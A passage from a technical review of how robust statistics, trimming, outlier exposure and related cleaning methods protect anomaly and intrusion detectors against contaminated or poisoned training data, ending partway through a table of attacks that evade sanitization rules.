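Excluding suspicious members can work well when the contamination is accidental. Kamiguchi and Nishio (2026), in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation*, study groups of household and industrial devices in which a few devices already have malware when training begins. After some initial rounds, the server sorts the members' models into two clusters and leaves out the cluster further from the shared model. On three network datasets, this method had F1 scores of 0.969, 0.838 and 0.823, compared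 with 0.916, 0.742 and 0.586 for a leading method that handles contamination without federated learning.

The method assumes that few members have infected devices and that infected devices make a member's model drift away from the others. A deliberate poisoner could try to keep its update close to the rest. In the procedure Kamiguchi and Nishio describe, the server leaves out one of the two clusters in every later round, even if all the members are clean. An honest member with unusual traffic could then lose its influence on the shared model, much as a micro-model vote can remove rare but harmless requests from the training data.

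Results from very small groups vary. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of three in which one member falsified 60% of its labels. That member's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 84.33%, while the combined detector remained stable. The system pools the members' decision trees instead of averaging parameters. It also uses labeled data, so the result is weak evidence about detectors that learn from unlabeled traffic.

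*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a much worse outcome for a model that predicts engine wear. When two of four members were hostile, taking the median or dropping extreme values gave exactly the same large error as plain averaging. The median needs an honest majority, and dropping extreme values removed only one value from each end, so it could not remove two hostile values on the same side.

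## Estimating the mean and covariance so that bad data cannot dominate

The defenses described so far compare models from different times or sites to decide what to remove. Robust statistics requires only that most of the data be good, so it works without timestamps or partner sites. An operator can use the robust estimates of the data's center and spread as the detector, or remove the points far from the center and train another detector on the rest.

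### How outliers hide themselves

The usual starting point is the Mahalanobis distance, which Payl uses in a simplified form. For a data point x with several measurements, it is

d(x) = √((x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m))

where m is the mean and S is the covariance matrix, a table that holds the variance of each measurement and shows how each pair of measurements varies together. The detector flags a point if d(x) is above a threshold. Payl leaves out the pairs, which can matter a lot. Suppose two sensors each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A point where both are 2 above their means has a distance of 2.1. If one is 2 above and the other 2 below, the distance is 8.9, although each reading on its own is no more unusual than before.

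With one measurement, the distance is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. Take these nine sensor readings:

10, 11, 9, 10, 12, 10, 11, 50, 52

The last two readings are clearly wrong. But the mean of all nine is 19.4 and the standard deviation is 17.9, so 50 is only 1.7 standard deviations out and passes a rule that flags anything beyond three. The seven readings closest together have a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 0.98, which puts 50 about 40 standard deviations out.

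*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) calls this masking. As with Payl, the harm comes mostly from the inflated standard deviation. A very small sample exaggerates the problem, since no value among nine can be more than 2.67 standard deviations from their mean. In larger samples, masking usually requires a group of outliers that hide one another.

Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst (2008), in *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, give a real example from a Philips factory that pressed thin metal parts for television sets. Engineers took nine measurements of each of the first 677 parts from a new production line. The ordinary Mahalanobis distances showed only a few isolated outliers. Distances based on robust estimates showed that 75 consecutive parts, 491 to 565, were strongly abnormal, and that something had also changed after the first 100 parts. The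 engineers investigated and interpreted both changes.

### How much bad data an estimate can withstand

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from the truth. The mean has the worst possible breakdown point, because one sufficiently large value can move it anywhere. The median withstands almost 50% bad data, which is the best possible, because beyond that the bad data could be mistaken for the good data. The corresponding measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median, multiplied by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation for normally distributed data.

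The table adds these robust estimates to the earlier Payl example, in which an attacker mixes copies of an attack into 200 normal packets. It assumes that the normal byte frequencies follow a bell curve.

| Copies of the attack | Distance using mean and standard deviation | Distance using median and MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 19 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 200 | 1.0 | no protection |

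Fifty copies are enough to hide the attack from a detector that uses the ordinary estimates, but not from one that uses the robust ones. At 200 copies, half the data is poison and the median can land anywhere between the two groups. A separate problem is that the MAD is zero for the many byte values missing from most packets, so any packet that contains one looks infinitely unusual.

M-estimators are a compromise between the mean and the median that limits each point's influence on the estimate. In Huber's version, a point's influence grows with its distance up to a fixed limit and then stays constant, while in Tukey's version it falls back to zero for distant points. This works well for a single measurement. But for the covariance of p measurements, *Breakdown Properties of the M-Estimators of Multivariate Scatter* (2014) shows that the breakdown point is at most 1/(p + 1), which is 2.2%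 for 44 measurements.

The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) avoids this decline. Its breakdown point depends on a number h that the operator chooses, and it can be close to 50% for any number of measurements.

| Estimate | Breakdown point |
|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation, ordinary covariance | practically 0% |
| Median, MAD | about 50% |
| M-estimate of the covariance of p measurements | at most 1/(p + 1) |
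| MCD with h equal to three quarters of the data | about 25% |
| MCD with the smallest useful h | about 50% |

These limits depend on how much of the data is bad, regardless of when it arrived. One poisoned item an hour can defeat a vote among micro-models but is far too little to break the MCD. A flood of attack packets that makes up 40% of a recording would break an MCD set to withstand 25% bad data, even if the packets all arrived in a few slices and a vote would have removed them.

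### The minimum covariance determinant

Rousseeuw introduced the MCD in the mid-1980s. Out of n points, it finds the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant and uses their mean and covariance as the estimates. The determinant measures how much space a cloud of points occupies, taking correlations into account. When each point is a single measurement, the determinant is the variance, so for the nine readings and h = 7 the method picks the seven that lie closest together.

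Checking every possible subset is feasible for nine readings, which have only 36 subsets of seven. The 677 Philips parts have more than 10¹⁶⁰ subsets of three quarters of the parts. The method came into wide use only after 1999, when Rousseeuw and Van Driessen published a fast approximation called FastMCD. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, describe how it works:

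1. Draw p + 1 points at random, where p is the number of measurements, and compute their mean and covariance.
2. Compute every point's Mahalanobis distance from that mean, and keep the h nearest points.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those h points, recompute all n distances, and again keep the h nearest. This is the concentration step, or C-step. Do it twice.
4. Repeat from the beginning many times, and save the ten subsets with the smallest determinants.
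5. Continue the C-steps on those ten until their determinants stop falling, and choose the smallest.

Suppose the random draw from the nine readings is 11 and 50, whose mean is 30.5. The seven readings nearest to 30.5 are 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 50, with a variance of 222. Their mean is 16.3. One C-step then selects the seven readings nearest to 16.3, which removes the 50 and leaves the seven good readings, with a variance of 0.95.

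A C-step can never increase the determinant, for three reasons:

- The squared distances of the h old points, measured with their own mean and covariance, average exactly p (if the covariance divides by h). The new points are the h nearest, so their average is p or less.
- If that average is at most p, the new points' spread around the old mean has a determinant no larger than the old one. This follows from the rule that the geometric mean of positive numbers is never larger than their ordinary mean, applied to the ratios between the new and old spread along p suitable directions.
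- Measuring the new points' spread around their own mean makes the determinant smaller still, or leaves it unchanged if the mean has not moved. Cator and Lopuhaä prove this in *Central limit theorem and influence function for the MCD estimators* (2009).

Since there are only finitely many subsets, the C-steps must eventually stop. They may stop at a subset that another C-step cannot improve but that is not the best overall, so the algorithm tries many starting points. It starts from p + 1 points rather than h because a small draw is much more likely to be clean, meaning free of bad data. If 10% of the Philips parts were bad, about 35% of random draws of ten parts would be clean, but a random draw of 507 parts almost never would be.

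But the chance of a clean draw falls quickly as the number of measurements grows. With 44 measurements and 25% bad data, only about one draw in 400,000 is clean. Some draws that include bad data will still lead to the right subset, as 11 and 50 did. However, the breakdown point applies to the exact MCD, which FastMCD may not find. A later version, DetMCD, replaces the random draws with six fixed starting estimates. It is faster and gives the same answer every time.

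### Correcting the spread and using more of the data

The h most tightly packed points are less spread out than the good data as a whole, so the algorithm multiplies their covariance by a correction factor. For data that follows a bell curve, the factor is

c = α / F(q)

where α = h/n, q is the value that a chi-squared variable with p degrees of freedom stays below with probability α, and F(q) is the probability that a chi-squared variable with p + 2 degrees of freedom stays below the same value. For seven readings out of nine, c is about 2.5. The standard deviation rises from 0.98 to 1.5, and the reading of 50 is then 26 standard deviations out instead of 40. The factor assumes that the omitted points are the outer part of the good data. Here they are faulty readings, so the corrected spread is somewhat too wide.

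The algorithm then brings back good points that the subset left out. It keeps every point whose robust distance is below a cutoff, which should include about 97.5% of good data. The cutoff is 2.24 for one measurement and 4.36 for nine. The algorithm then computes an ordinary mean and covariance from the points it kept, with another small correction. This reweighting makes the estimates much more precise without lowering the breakdown point.

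Statisticians measure that precision as efficiency. An efficiency of 20% means the ordinary covariance would need a fifth as much clean data to be equally precise. With ten measurements and h at half the data, reweighting raises the efficiency of the estimated variances from 20.5% to 82%. With h at three quarters, it rises from 45.9% to 88%. In their 2008 review, Hubert and colleagues typically use three quarters because they consider protection against 25% bad data sufficient for most applications.

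### Choosing h without knowing how much is bad

If h is too large, the subset has to include some of the bad points. In the example, with h = 8 the subset has to include one of the faulty readings, and the standard deviation jumps to 14. If h is too small, the estimates use less data than they could.

Li and Jin (2026), in *Initial Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*, propose choosing h from the data. For each h, they compute the distance from the subset's center to the nearest point outside the subset. This distance peaks when the subset contains all the good points and the next one would have to be an outlier. For the nine readings, after correcting the spread, it behaves as follows:

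| h | Distance to the nearest reading left out |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 26 |
| 8 | 2.0 |

The rule picks h = 7, the first h whose distance is at least as large as that of every nearby h. Li and Jin also tried the rule on two recordings from a small water-circulation system. In the recording of normal operation, the first peak came when the subset held nearly all the data. In the recording with an unbalanced rotor, it came earlier.

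Their theory covers a small amount of contamination at a single point, which leaves a gap between good and bad data. An attacker could fill the gap with intermediate values so no clear peak appears. An operator worried about poisoning may do better to set h from the largest share of the data that an attacker could plausibly supply.

### Too many measurements, and minorities that are not bad

The MCD needs more points than measurements in the subset, and Hubert and colleagues recommend at least five data points per measurement. Rousseeuw and Hubert advise using other methods above about 20 measurements. One of these is robust principal component analysis, a relative of the MCD that first reduces the data to a few main directions. Another is the minimum regularized covariance determinant, which minimizes the determinant of a mixture,

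ρT + (1 − ρ)S

where S is the covariance of the subset, T is a fixed matrix that the operator chooses and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. The mixture never has a determinant of zero, so the method works even with more measurements than data points. *The Minimum Regularized Covariance Determinant estimator* (2017) proves that a modified C-step still never increases it.

The determinant can be zero even with plenty of data. This happens when all the points in a subset lie on a flat surface, for example because one measurement has the same value in all of them. Suppose a pump is running in 70% of a plant's records and h is 75% of the data. If an attacker changed another 5% of the records to show the pump running, the MCD could choose a subset in which it always runs, and the distance formula would no longer work. The breakdown point in this case is therefore only about 5%, not 25%. Payl's data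 has this problem even without an attack, because the 256 byte frequencies of a packet always add up to 1. Every subset therefore has a determinant of zero unless the operator drops one of the frequencies or uses the regularized version. Either way, Payl would need a separate estimate for each packet length, and five packets per measurement would mean about 1,280 packets of each length.

A robust estimate also treats any sufficiently distinct minority as outliers, whether or not it is harmful. Hubert and colleagues describe a sky survey of 132,402 objects in which the robust distances separated a large group, mostly stars, from a smaller group much further out, mostly galaxies. If a plant spends a fifth of its time in a second operating mode, the MCD could likewise flag all the data from that mode.

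### Finding outliers that act together

When each data point has many measurements, poisoned points can shift an estimate even if none of them looks extreme. Suppose each point has 400 independent measurements, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A normal point then lies about 20 from the center, because its squared deviations add up to about 400. An attacker adds poisoned points that make up 5% of the data, with every measurement equal to 1. Each value is ordinary, and the points also lie 20 from the center, so a rule based on distance would keep them. But they all lie in the same direction from the center, so they shift the mean by 5% of 20, or 1.

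Taking the median of each measurement separately gives a slightly larger error than the mean. Each median shifts by only 0.066, but over 400 measurements these shifts combine into an error of 1.3. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) shows that this kind of error grows with the square root of the number of measurements. The classical estimators that avoid it take too long to compute.

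*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) presents fast methods. These methods use the fact that points can shift the mean only if they lie far out in a common direction, which also increases the variance in that direction. If a share ε of the data shifts the mean by δ, it adds at least about δ²/ε to the variance. In the example, that is 1/0.05 = 20 in a direction where the variance should be 1.

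Their filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the data.
2. Find the direction in which the variance is largest.
3. If the variance there is not much larger than clean data should have, return the mean.
4. Otherwise, remove points that lie far out in that direction and start again.

The filter removes some good points, but its selection rule ensures that it removes more bad ones on average. It may leave in bad points that pull in different directions, because their effects largely cancel out. This is acceptable for a detector that uses only the mean and covariance, but the filter would be useless for Anagram, which can learn an attack from any copy left in the data.

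The simple version requires the variance of the clean data, which an operator with poisoned data can only estimate. The original methods also needed too much data for practical use. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) proves that the filter needs close to the smallest possible amount and works under much weaker assumptions about the data. Researchers are still trying to combine speed with the smallest possible error. *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (2026) describes a version of the trimmed mean that achieves the best possible error rate but has no known fast algorithm, while simple methods that reweight the data are both fast and accurate.

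### The error that no estimator can remove

Even the best estimator has an error roughly proportional to ε, the share of bad data, and collecting more data does not reduce this error. Diakonikolas and Kane prove this for normally distributed data, even when the attacker can only add points and cannot see the good ones.

The proof constructs two situations that produce data with the same distribution. In both, a sensor's normal readings have a standard deviation of 1, but their mean is 10 in one and 10.13 in the other. If both bell curves are drawn on the same axes, the area under their upper outline is about 5% larger than the area under either curve. When the true mean is 10, the attacker adds readings that fill the gap between that curve and the outline, on the right. When it is 10.13, the attacker fills the gap on the left. In both cases, the poison makes up 5% of the data and the combined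 distribution follows the outline. The readings therefore can't reveal which mean is the true one, and any estimate is wrong by at least 0.066 in one of the two cases.

With 10% poison the unavoidable error is about 0.14 standard deviations, and with 1% it is about 0.013. If the operator knows only that the standard deviation of the good data is at most σ, the unavoidable error can be larger, on the order of σ√ε, where ε is the fraction of the data that is poisoned. At 1% poison that is about 0.1 standard deviations.

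The reweighted MCD is close to the limit in simple cases. For example, an attacker who supplies 10% of the readings could place them two standard deviations above the mean, just inside the cutoff. These readings would get full weight and shift the estimated mean by about 0.2 standard deviations.

An error of this size makes little difference to detecting an attack 20 standard deviations from the mean, but it matters for attacks that are close to normal. It could matter more if the attacker can add another small shift each time the operator retrains the detector.

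### Eleven detectors on data from a water plant

The MCD was among the 11 detectors that Ozbek and colleagues tested in August 2026. They used recordings from SWaT, the small water-treatment plant that Nijsse and colleagues also used. The data had 449,919 rows with 44 measurements each, and 12% of the rows came from attacks. They contaminated the training data in three ways:

- adding attack rows chosen at random
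- adding the attack rows closest to the average normal row
- adding a little random noise to normal rows.

The amount ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data. The table shows each detector's F1 score after clean training and its largest loss over all combinations of method and amount.

| Detector | What its score is based on | F1 after clean training | Largest loss | F1 after that loss |
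|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | error in reconstructing 30 rows in sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor | density of training data compared with 20 neighbors | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Angle-based detector | variation in the angles to 10 neighbors | 0.874 | 0.674 | 0.200 |
| Autoencoder | error in reconstructing one row | 0.867 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Nearest neighbors | distance to the fifth-nearest training row | 0.848 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
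| One-class SVM | position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
| Principal component analysis | error after reducing the data to its main directions | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histograms | rarity of each value on its own | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| Cluster-based detector | distance from clusters of training data | 0.754 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Isolation forest | number of random splits needed to isolate a row | 0.733 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
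| MCD | robust Mahalanobis distance | 0.726 | 0.126 | 0.600 |

Detectors that compare a row with its nearest neighbors did very well after clean training and very badly after contamination. Adding just 1% of random attack rows cut the local outlier factor's score from 0.876 to about 0.398. The nearest-neighbor detector accepts an attack once the training data contains only five similar poisoned rows, so it is almost as easy to poison as Anagram. The test may overstate the effect because it split the rows at random. Neighboring rows in a recording are often nearly identical, so the poison probably contained close copies of the attack rows in the test set.

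Isolation forest's performance did not drop, but it missed 42% of attack rows even when trained on clean data. Principal component analysis's lowest F1 score was higher than isolation forest's score with clean data, so an operator who compared only the drops in performance would choose the wrong detector.

Although the MCD is designed to resist outliers, it had only the fifth-smallest loss. Its low score after clean training suggests that the model itself fits the plant poorly. The MCD assumes that normal data forms a single elliptical cloud, but pumps and valves switch between a few fixed states. *Outlier detection in non-elliptical data by kernel MRCD* (2020) adapts the regularized MCD to other shapes, but the benchmark used the standard version, with its default h and a random sample of 50,000 training rows. The benchmark data also had more than twice as many measurements as Rousseeuw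 and Hubert recommend.

The contamination also barely tested the MCD's main advantage, a high breakdown point, which protects against extreme values. Sensor readings have physical limits, and the researchers rescaled each measurement to a range of about 0 to 1, so the data contained no enormous values, even one of which can distort ordinary principal component analysis. Attack rows made up at most 9.1% of the final training data, and the researchers took them from existing recordings without optimizing them against any detector. The small losses are therefore weak evidence of how these detectors would perform against poison designed for them.

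Setting the thresholds on clean, labeled data probably helped the less robust methods too, because the researchers chose a new threshold for each contaminated model. If poison inflates a detector's estimate of the spread, all its distances shrink, and a lower threshold can compensate for much of that. An operator without labels would have to keep the old threshold or calculate a new one from the poisoned data, and masking would then have its full effect.

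## Trimming suspect items while the detector is being fitted

The concentration step in the MCD algorithm keeps the h points that best fit the current mean and covariance, then re-estimates both from those points. The same loop, called trimming, works with many other detectors. The operator fits the detector to all the data, scores every item, drops the share that fits worst, refits to the rest, and repeats until the kept items stop changing. Wang and Stolfo's suggestion to train, remove the outliers and train again amounts to one round of trimming.

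### Why the loss cannot rise

Fitting a detector usually means choosing parameters θ that minimize a loss, which is high for items that the model fits badly. For an autoencoder the loss is the reconstruction error. Ordinary training adds up the loss over all n items, but trimmed fitting adds it up over only h of them, and chooses which h at the same time as the parameters:

minimize Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ) over θ and S, where i runs over S and S contains h items

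Trying every possible S would take too long. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) alternates between two steps:

1. Hold θ fixed and let S be the h items with the smallest loss.
2. Hold S fixed and refit θ to those items.

Neither step can raise the total. The first selects the h items with the smallest sum under the current model, and the second can keep the old parameters if no others are better. As with the MCD's concentration steps, the total must eventually stop falling. This argument assumes an exact refit, but neural networks learn in small steps from random batches, and such a step can occasionally raise the loss.

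### A bad start and a wrong contamination ratio

A falling loss does not guarantee that the remaining data is getting cleaner. Suppose a sensor's normal readings are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and an attacker adds four readings of 14. The model is a single number, the mean of the kept readings, and each reading's loss is its squared distance from that mean.

| Readings to keep | Starting value | Readings kept at the end | Loss |
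|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.9 (mean of all ten) | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 14 | 7, 8, 14, 14, 14, 14 | 56.8 |
| 7 | 8.9 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 14 | 79.4 |
| 4 | 8.9 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 14 | 14, 14, 14, 14 | 0 |

With the right number of readings to keep, the loop removes the attack if it starts from the mean of all the data, but gets stuck with all four attack readings if it starts from 14. Running the loop from several starting points and choosing the result with the lowest loss, as FastMCD does, would solve this, but training a large neural network many times takes a lot of computation.

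The last three rows show what happens when the operator assumes the wrong contamination ratio. Keeping seven readings assumes 30% contamination when the true figure is 40%, so one attack reading has to stay. Keeping four removes all the attack readings and only two normal ones when the loop begins from the ordinary start. But the loop can also end up keeping only the attack readings, which gives a loss of zero, the lowest possible. An operator who tried several starts and chose the lowest loss would choose that result. Trimming can keep identical copies and discard normal data that varies, because the copies fit one another perfectly.

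A fixed quota also lets an attacker use decoys. Suppose the operator drops the worst 5% of 10,000 items. An attacker could send 500 obviously abnormal items to use up the quota, and poison that fits slightly better would stay. Further rounds don't help, because the decoys still fit worst.

Public datasets give little guidance on what ratio to assume. Patra and Ben Taieb (2025), in *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination*, cite a review of 57 benchmark datasets in which the median share of anomalies was 5% and about 30% of the datasets contained 10% or more anomalies. Researchers assembled these datasets for testing, so their ratios may differ from those in a particular operator's recordings.

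Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize rare items, so anomalies often have a noticeably higher loss early in training, which makes them easier to trim. But without labels, an operator cannot tell when to stop training. In *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a network on a contaminated set of photographs of factory products. Its ability to locate defects improved for about 500 training steps and then got much worse.

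### Five detectors that must all agree

A detector trained on an attack may score that attack as normal. In *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021) therefore split the training data at random into five parts and fit a simple detector to each. Every detector scores the whole dataset and flags the most anomalous γ percent, and an item is kept only if none of the five flags it.

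A neural network then trains on the kept items to turn raw data into useful features. The five detectors start again with the new features, which usually separate normal items from anomalies better, and the cycle repeats. The researchers cleaned the data often at first (after passes 1, 2, 5 and 10, for example) and later once every 500 passes. They trained the final detector on the items that remained.

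The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with one class treated as normal and the rest as anomalies. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item. With 10% contamination, the AUC of a leading detector fell from 92.1% to 83.6%, and cleaning raised it to 89.9%.

The strict rule worked better than majority voting. At 6% contamination, the AUC was 85.5% without cleaning, 89.3% when a majority of the five detectors decided, and 91.0% when all five had to agree. However, when the method caught 80% of the anomalies at that contamination level, about 72% of the images it removed were normal, or roughly 13% of all the normal images.

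In a vote among micro-models, the equivalent rule is V = 0, which would remove any page that nobody opened during at least one time slice. The rule is more practical with random parts, because once there are a few dozen requests for a new page, they will usually be spread across all five parts, even if they all date from last week. The method therefore handles concept drift better, and it needs no timestamps.

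But splitting the data at random also spreads a burst of attacks across the parts, whereas slicing by time would confine it to one or two slices. If an attacker sends 20 copies of an attack within an hour, there is a 94% chance that every part will contain at least one. An attacker who sends a copy every hour can defeat both kinds of split.

The method also needs an estimate of the contamination ratio. Yoon and colleagues recommend setting γ to between one and two times the true ratio, and they used twice the ratio in their image tests. For operators who don't know the ratio, they propose Otsu's method, which splits the scores into two groups so as to minimize the variation within each group. This lowered performance only slightly in their tests. On CIFAR-10 with 6% contamination, the AUC was 90.6%, compared with 91.0% when they knew the ratio. However, Otsu's method assumes that the scores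 form two groups, which a poisoner could try to prevent.

### Using the suspects as examples of what is abnormal

Removing suspects also throws away information about what anomalies look like. *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2022) keeps the suspects and trains the detector to reject them. It trains a single network with a normal loss Lₙ, which is low for items the detector treats as normal, and an abnormal loss Lₐ, which is low for items it treats as abnormal. In one simple detector, Lₙ is the squared distance from a center and Lₐ is 1/Lₙ, so training pulls normal items toward the center and pushes suspects away.

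Each item has a label yᵢ, which is 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal. The total loss is

Σ [(1 − yᵢ)Lₙ(xᵢ) + yᵢLₐ(xᵢ)]

and the number of items labeled 1 must equal the assumed contamination ratio times the number of items. Training alternates between adjusting the network and choosing the labels. Changing an item's label from 0 to 1 lowers the total by Lₙ − Lₐ, so the best choice is to give the label 1 to the items for which that difference is largest. As with trimming, each step improves the total, and the process settles at a solution that may not be the best one overall. To save memory, the researchers applied the quota to each small batch of data separately, which is only approximately the same.

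They also tried a softer version that gives suspects a label of 0.5, so half of each loss applies. The table shows AUC in percent. "Refinement" is the cleaning approach of Yoon and colleagues, applied to the same detector.

| Data | Contamination | No cleaning | Refinement | Labels of 1 | Labels of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10% | 91.3 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing pictures | 10% | 85.0 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
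| MVTec factory products | 20% | 89.4 | 93.2 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| Video of a footpath | 10% | 85.2 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 86.8 |
| Video of a footpath | 20% | 76.0 | 74.9 | 59.6 | 79.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the same detector scored 95.7% with clean training data, so the method recovered most of the loss. On the video, labels of 1 did far more harm than leaving the anomalies in, probably because mistakes reinforce themselves. If the method labels a normal frame as abnormal, training pushes that frame away from the normal ones, and it looks even more abnormal in the next round. Yoon and colleagues had similarly warned against training on suspects, because most of the items their method removed were normal.

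Labels of 0.5 seem safer than labels of 1. On one set of network records, labels of 1 lowered the F1 score from 98.4% to 89.1%, while labels of 0.5 raised it slightly to 98.6%.

Qiu and colleagues also tested what happens when the operator misjudges the contamination ratio. On CIFAR-10, an error of five percentage points lowered AUC by at most 1.4 points. This is reassuring for small errors, but it doesn't cover an attacker who fills the quota with decoys.

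### Successors that do not ask for the ratio

Recent methods try to avoid estimating the contamination ratio. Zhang and colleagues also train five detectors on random parts of the data, but they average the scores and keep the 40% of items with the lowest averages. The operator need only assume that the best-fitting 40% is mostly clean. The drawback is that the final detector never trains on the other 60%, including any normal items that are a little unusual. Five parts worked better than one or three, where each detector learned more of the anomalies, and better than seven, where each had too few normal images.

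Safarov and colleagues start with a detector that stores small patches of the training images and measures how far each new patch is from the nearest stored one. Because a complete store would include the defects, they draw 100 random stores, each holding 10% of the patches, and average the distances. Each rare defect is missing from most stores, so its average distance stays large, while a normal patch has close matches in nearly all of them.

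A neural network learns to reproduce these averages and then trains further on the images with low scores. An image qualifies if its most suspicious patch scores below

median + k × MAD

where k rises from 0 to 1 during training. The network therefore begins with the half of the images that look most normal and gradually takes in more. This assumes that most of the images are normal, but it doesn't require the actual ratio.

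Both methods build on Dinomaly, a leading detector for images, and both teams used Real-IAD, a set of photographs of 30 kinds of industrial object. The table shows the AUC in percent for whole images. Every row except the one for Zhang and colleagues comes from tests by Safarov and colleagues.

| Method | Clean | 10% abnormal | 20% abnormal | 40% abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly without cleaning | 92.4 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
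| SoftPatch (2022), which discards suspicious patches | 91.7 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 88.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 93.4 | 91.5 | 89.8 | 87.0 |
| Safarov and colleagues | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 91.0 |

The benefit of keeping the best 40% looks small in this comparison, though the two teams' setups may differ in ways that affect the scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens once contamination reaches 20%, because each of the five detectors then learns more of the anomalies.

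The method by Safarov and colleagues did better still on the MVTec photographs. At 40% contamination, Dinomaly's AUC was 87.38% without cleaning and 99.16% with it. (Another table in the paper gives the uncleaned figure as 90.45%.) The test was demanding in one respect, because the contaminating images were also in the test set and the detector had to flag images it could have memorized. On clean data, the method usually lowered accuracy slightly. On another set of product photographs, for example, the AUC fell from 98.47% to 97.53%.

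Patra and Ben Taieb take a different approach for operators who bought a finished detector and have no access to its training data. They leave the detector alone and adjust its scores:

new score = s(x) + T(x)/β

Here s(x) is the detector's own score for how normal an item is, T(x) is a score from a second source, and β controls how much the second source counts. The second source could be a general model trained on images and text, or a local outlier factor computed on the incoming data. They prove when the adjustment moves the model closer to the true distribution of normal data. In effect, this requires the second source to raise the probability of normal items on average.

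This can help against poisoning if the attacker cannot influence the second source. A general image model trained elsewhere probably meets that condition. A local outlier factor computed on incoming data may not, because an attacker can make each malicious item look less isolated by sending many copies at once.

### Bopeto: watching how an item's reconstruction changes

Masakuna and colleagues call their cleaning method Bopeto, after the Lingala word for hygiene. Like the image methods, it uses the early stage of training, but it looks at how each item's score changes instead of the score itself. It works as follows:

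1. Train an autoencoder on all the data for only ten rounds.
2. After each round t, compute the cosine similarity sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ between item i and its reconstruction. The similarity is 1 if the two point in the same direction, whatever their size.
3. Compute the change since the previous round, δᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ = sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾ − sᵢ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾.
4. Compute the standard deviation of each item's changes. This single number is the item's score.
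5. Run an isolation forest on the scores and remove every item that it flags.

For example, suppose one item's similarity goes from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, while another's goes from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.55 and 0.80. Both end at 0.80, so their final reconstruction errors could be similar. But the first item's changes are all 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0, while the second's are 0.30, −0.25 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.25. Bopeto relies on a half-trained autoencoder reconstructing anomalies erratically, so that their similarities change more like the second item's.

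Masakuna and colleagues tested it with eight detectors on ten datasets, mostly network traffic and images but also card payments and heart recordings. They mixed anomalies into each dataset at nine levels, which ranged from 7.2% to 41.2% of the training data for the heart recordings. Cleaning improved the F1 score by 11.2% on average and accuracy by 7.3%, and it kept at least 90% of the normal items.

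The average combines very different results from different detectors. The local outlier factor, which depends heavily on clean data, improved from 0.33 to 0.80 on one set of network traffic, but an ordinary autoencoder gained nothing on four of the six non-image datasets. The researchers set the final detectors' thresholds using a fifth of the test data, which probably improved the results.

Bopeto removes items even from clean data, and the normal items it discards tend to be the unusual ones, as in a micro-model vote. It also works less well once anomalies exceed about 23% of the data, because their scores are then no longer rare.

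The operator does not have to supply a contamination ratio, but the isolation forest still needs a threshold, and without a supplied ratio it uses its own estimate. Masakuna and colleagues partly attribute the uneven number of wrongly removed items to how the forest sets this threshold, so the unknown ratio is still a problem, but at a later step.

All the contamination in these tests consisted of ordinary anomalies from existing datasets. The tests did not include poison designed to get past Bopeto.

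### Poison designed to pass the cleaning rule

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, found that removing outliers from a supervised classifier's training data greatly weakened supposedly optimal poisoning attacks. These attacks maximized the damage to the classifier without trying to avoid detection, so the poisoned points lay far from the real ones. Giving genuine examples the wrong labels did less damage to an undefended classifier, but those examples were much harder to filter out.

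In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five common cleaning rules. Each rule learns what is suspicious from the poisoned data itself.

| Rule | Points it removes | How the poison gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from center | those far from the average of their class | it stays just inside the allowed distance |
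| Slab | those far from that average along the line between the two class averages | it stays inside the allowed range |
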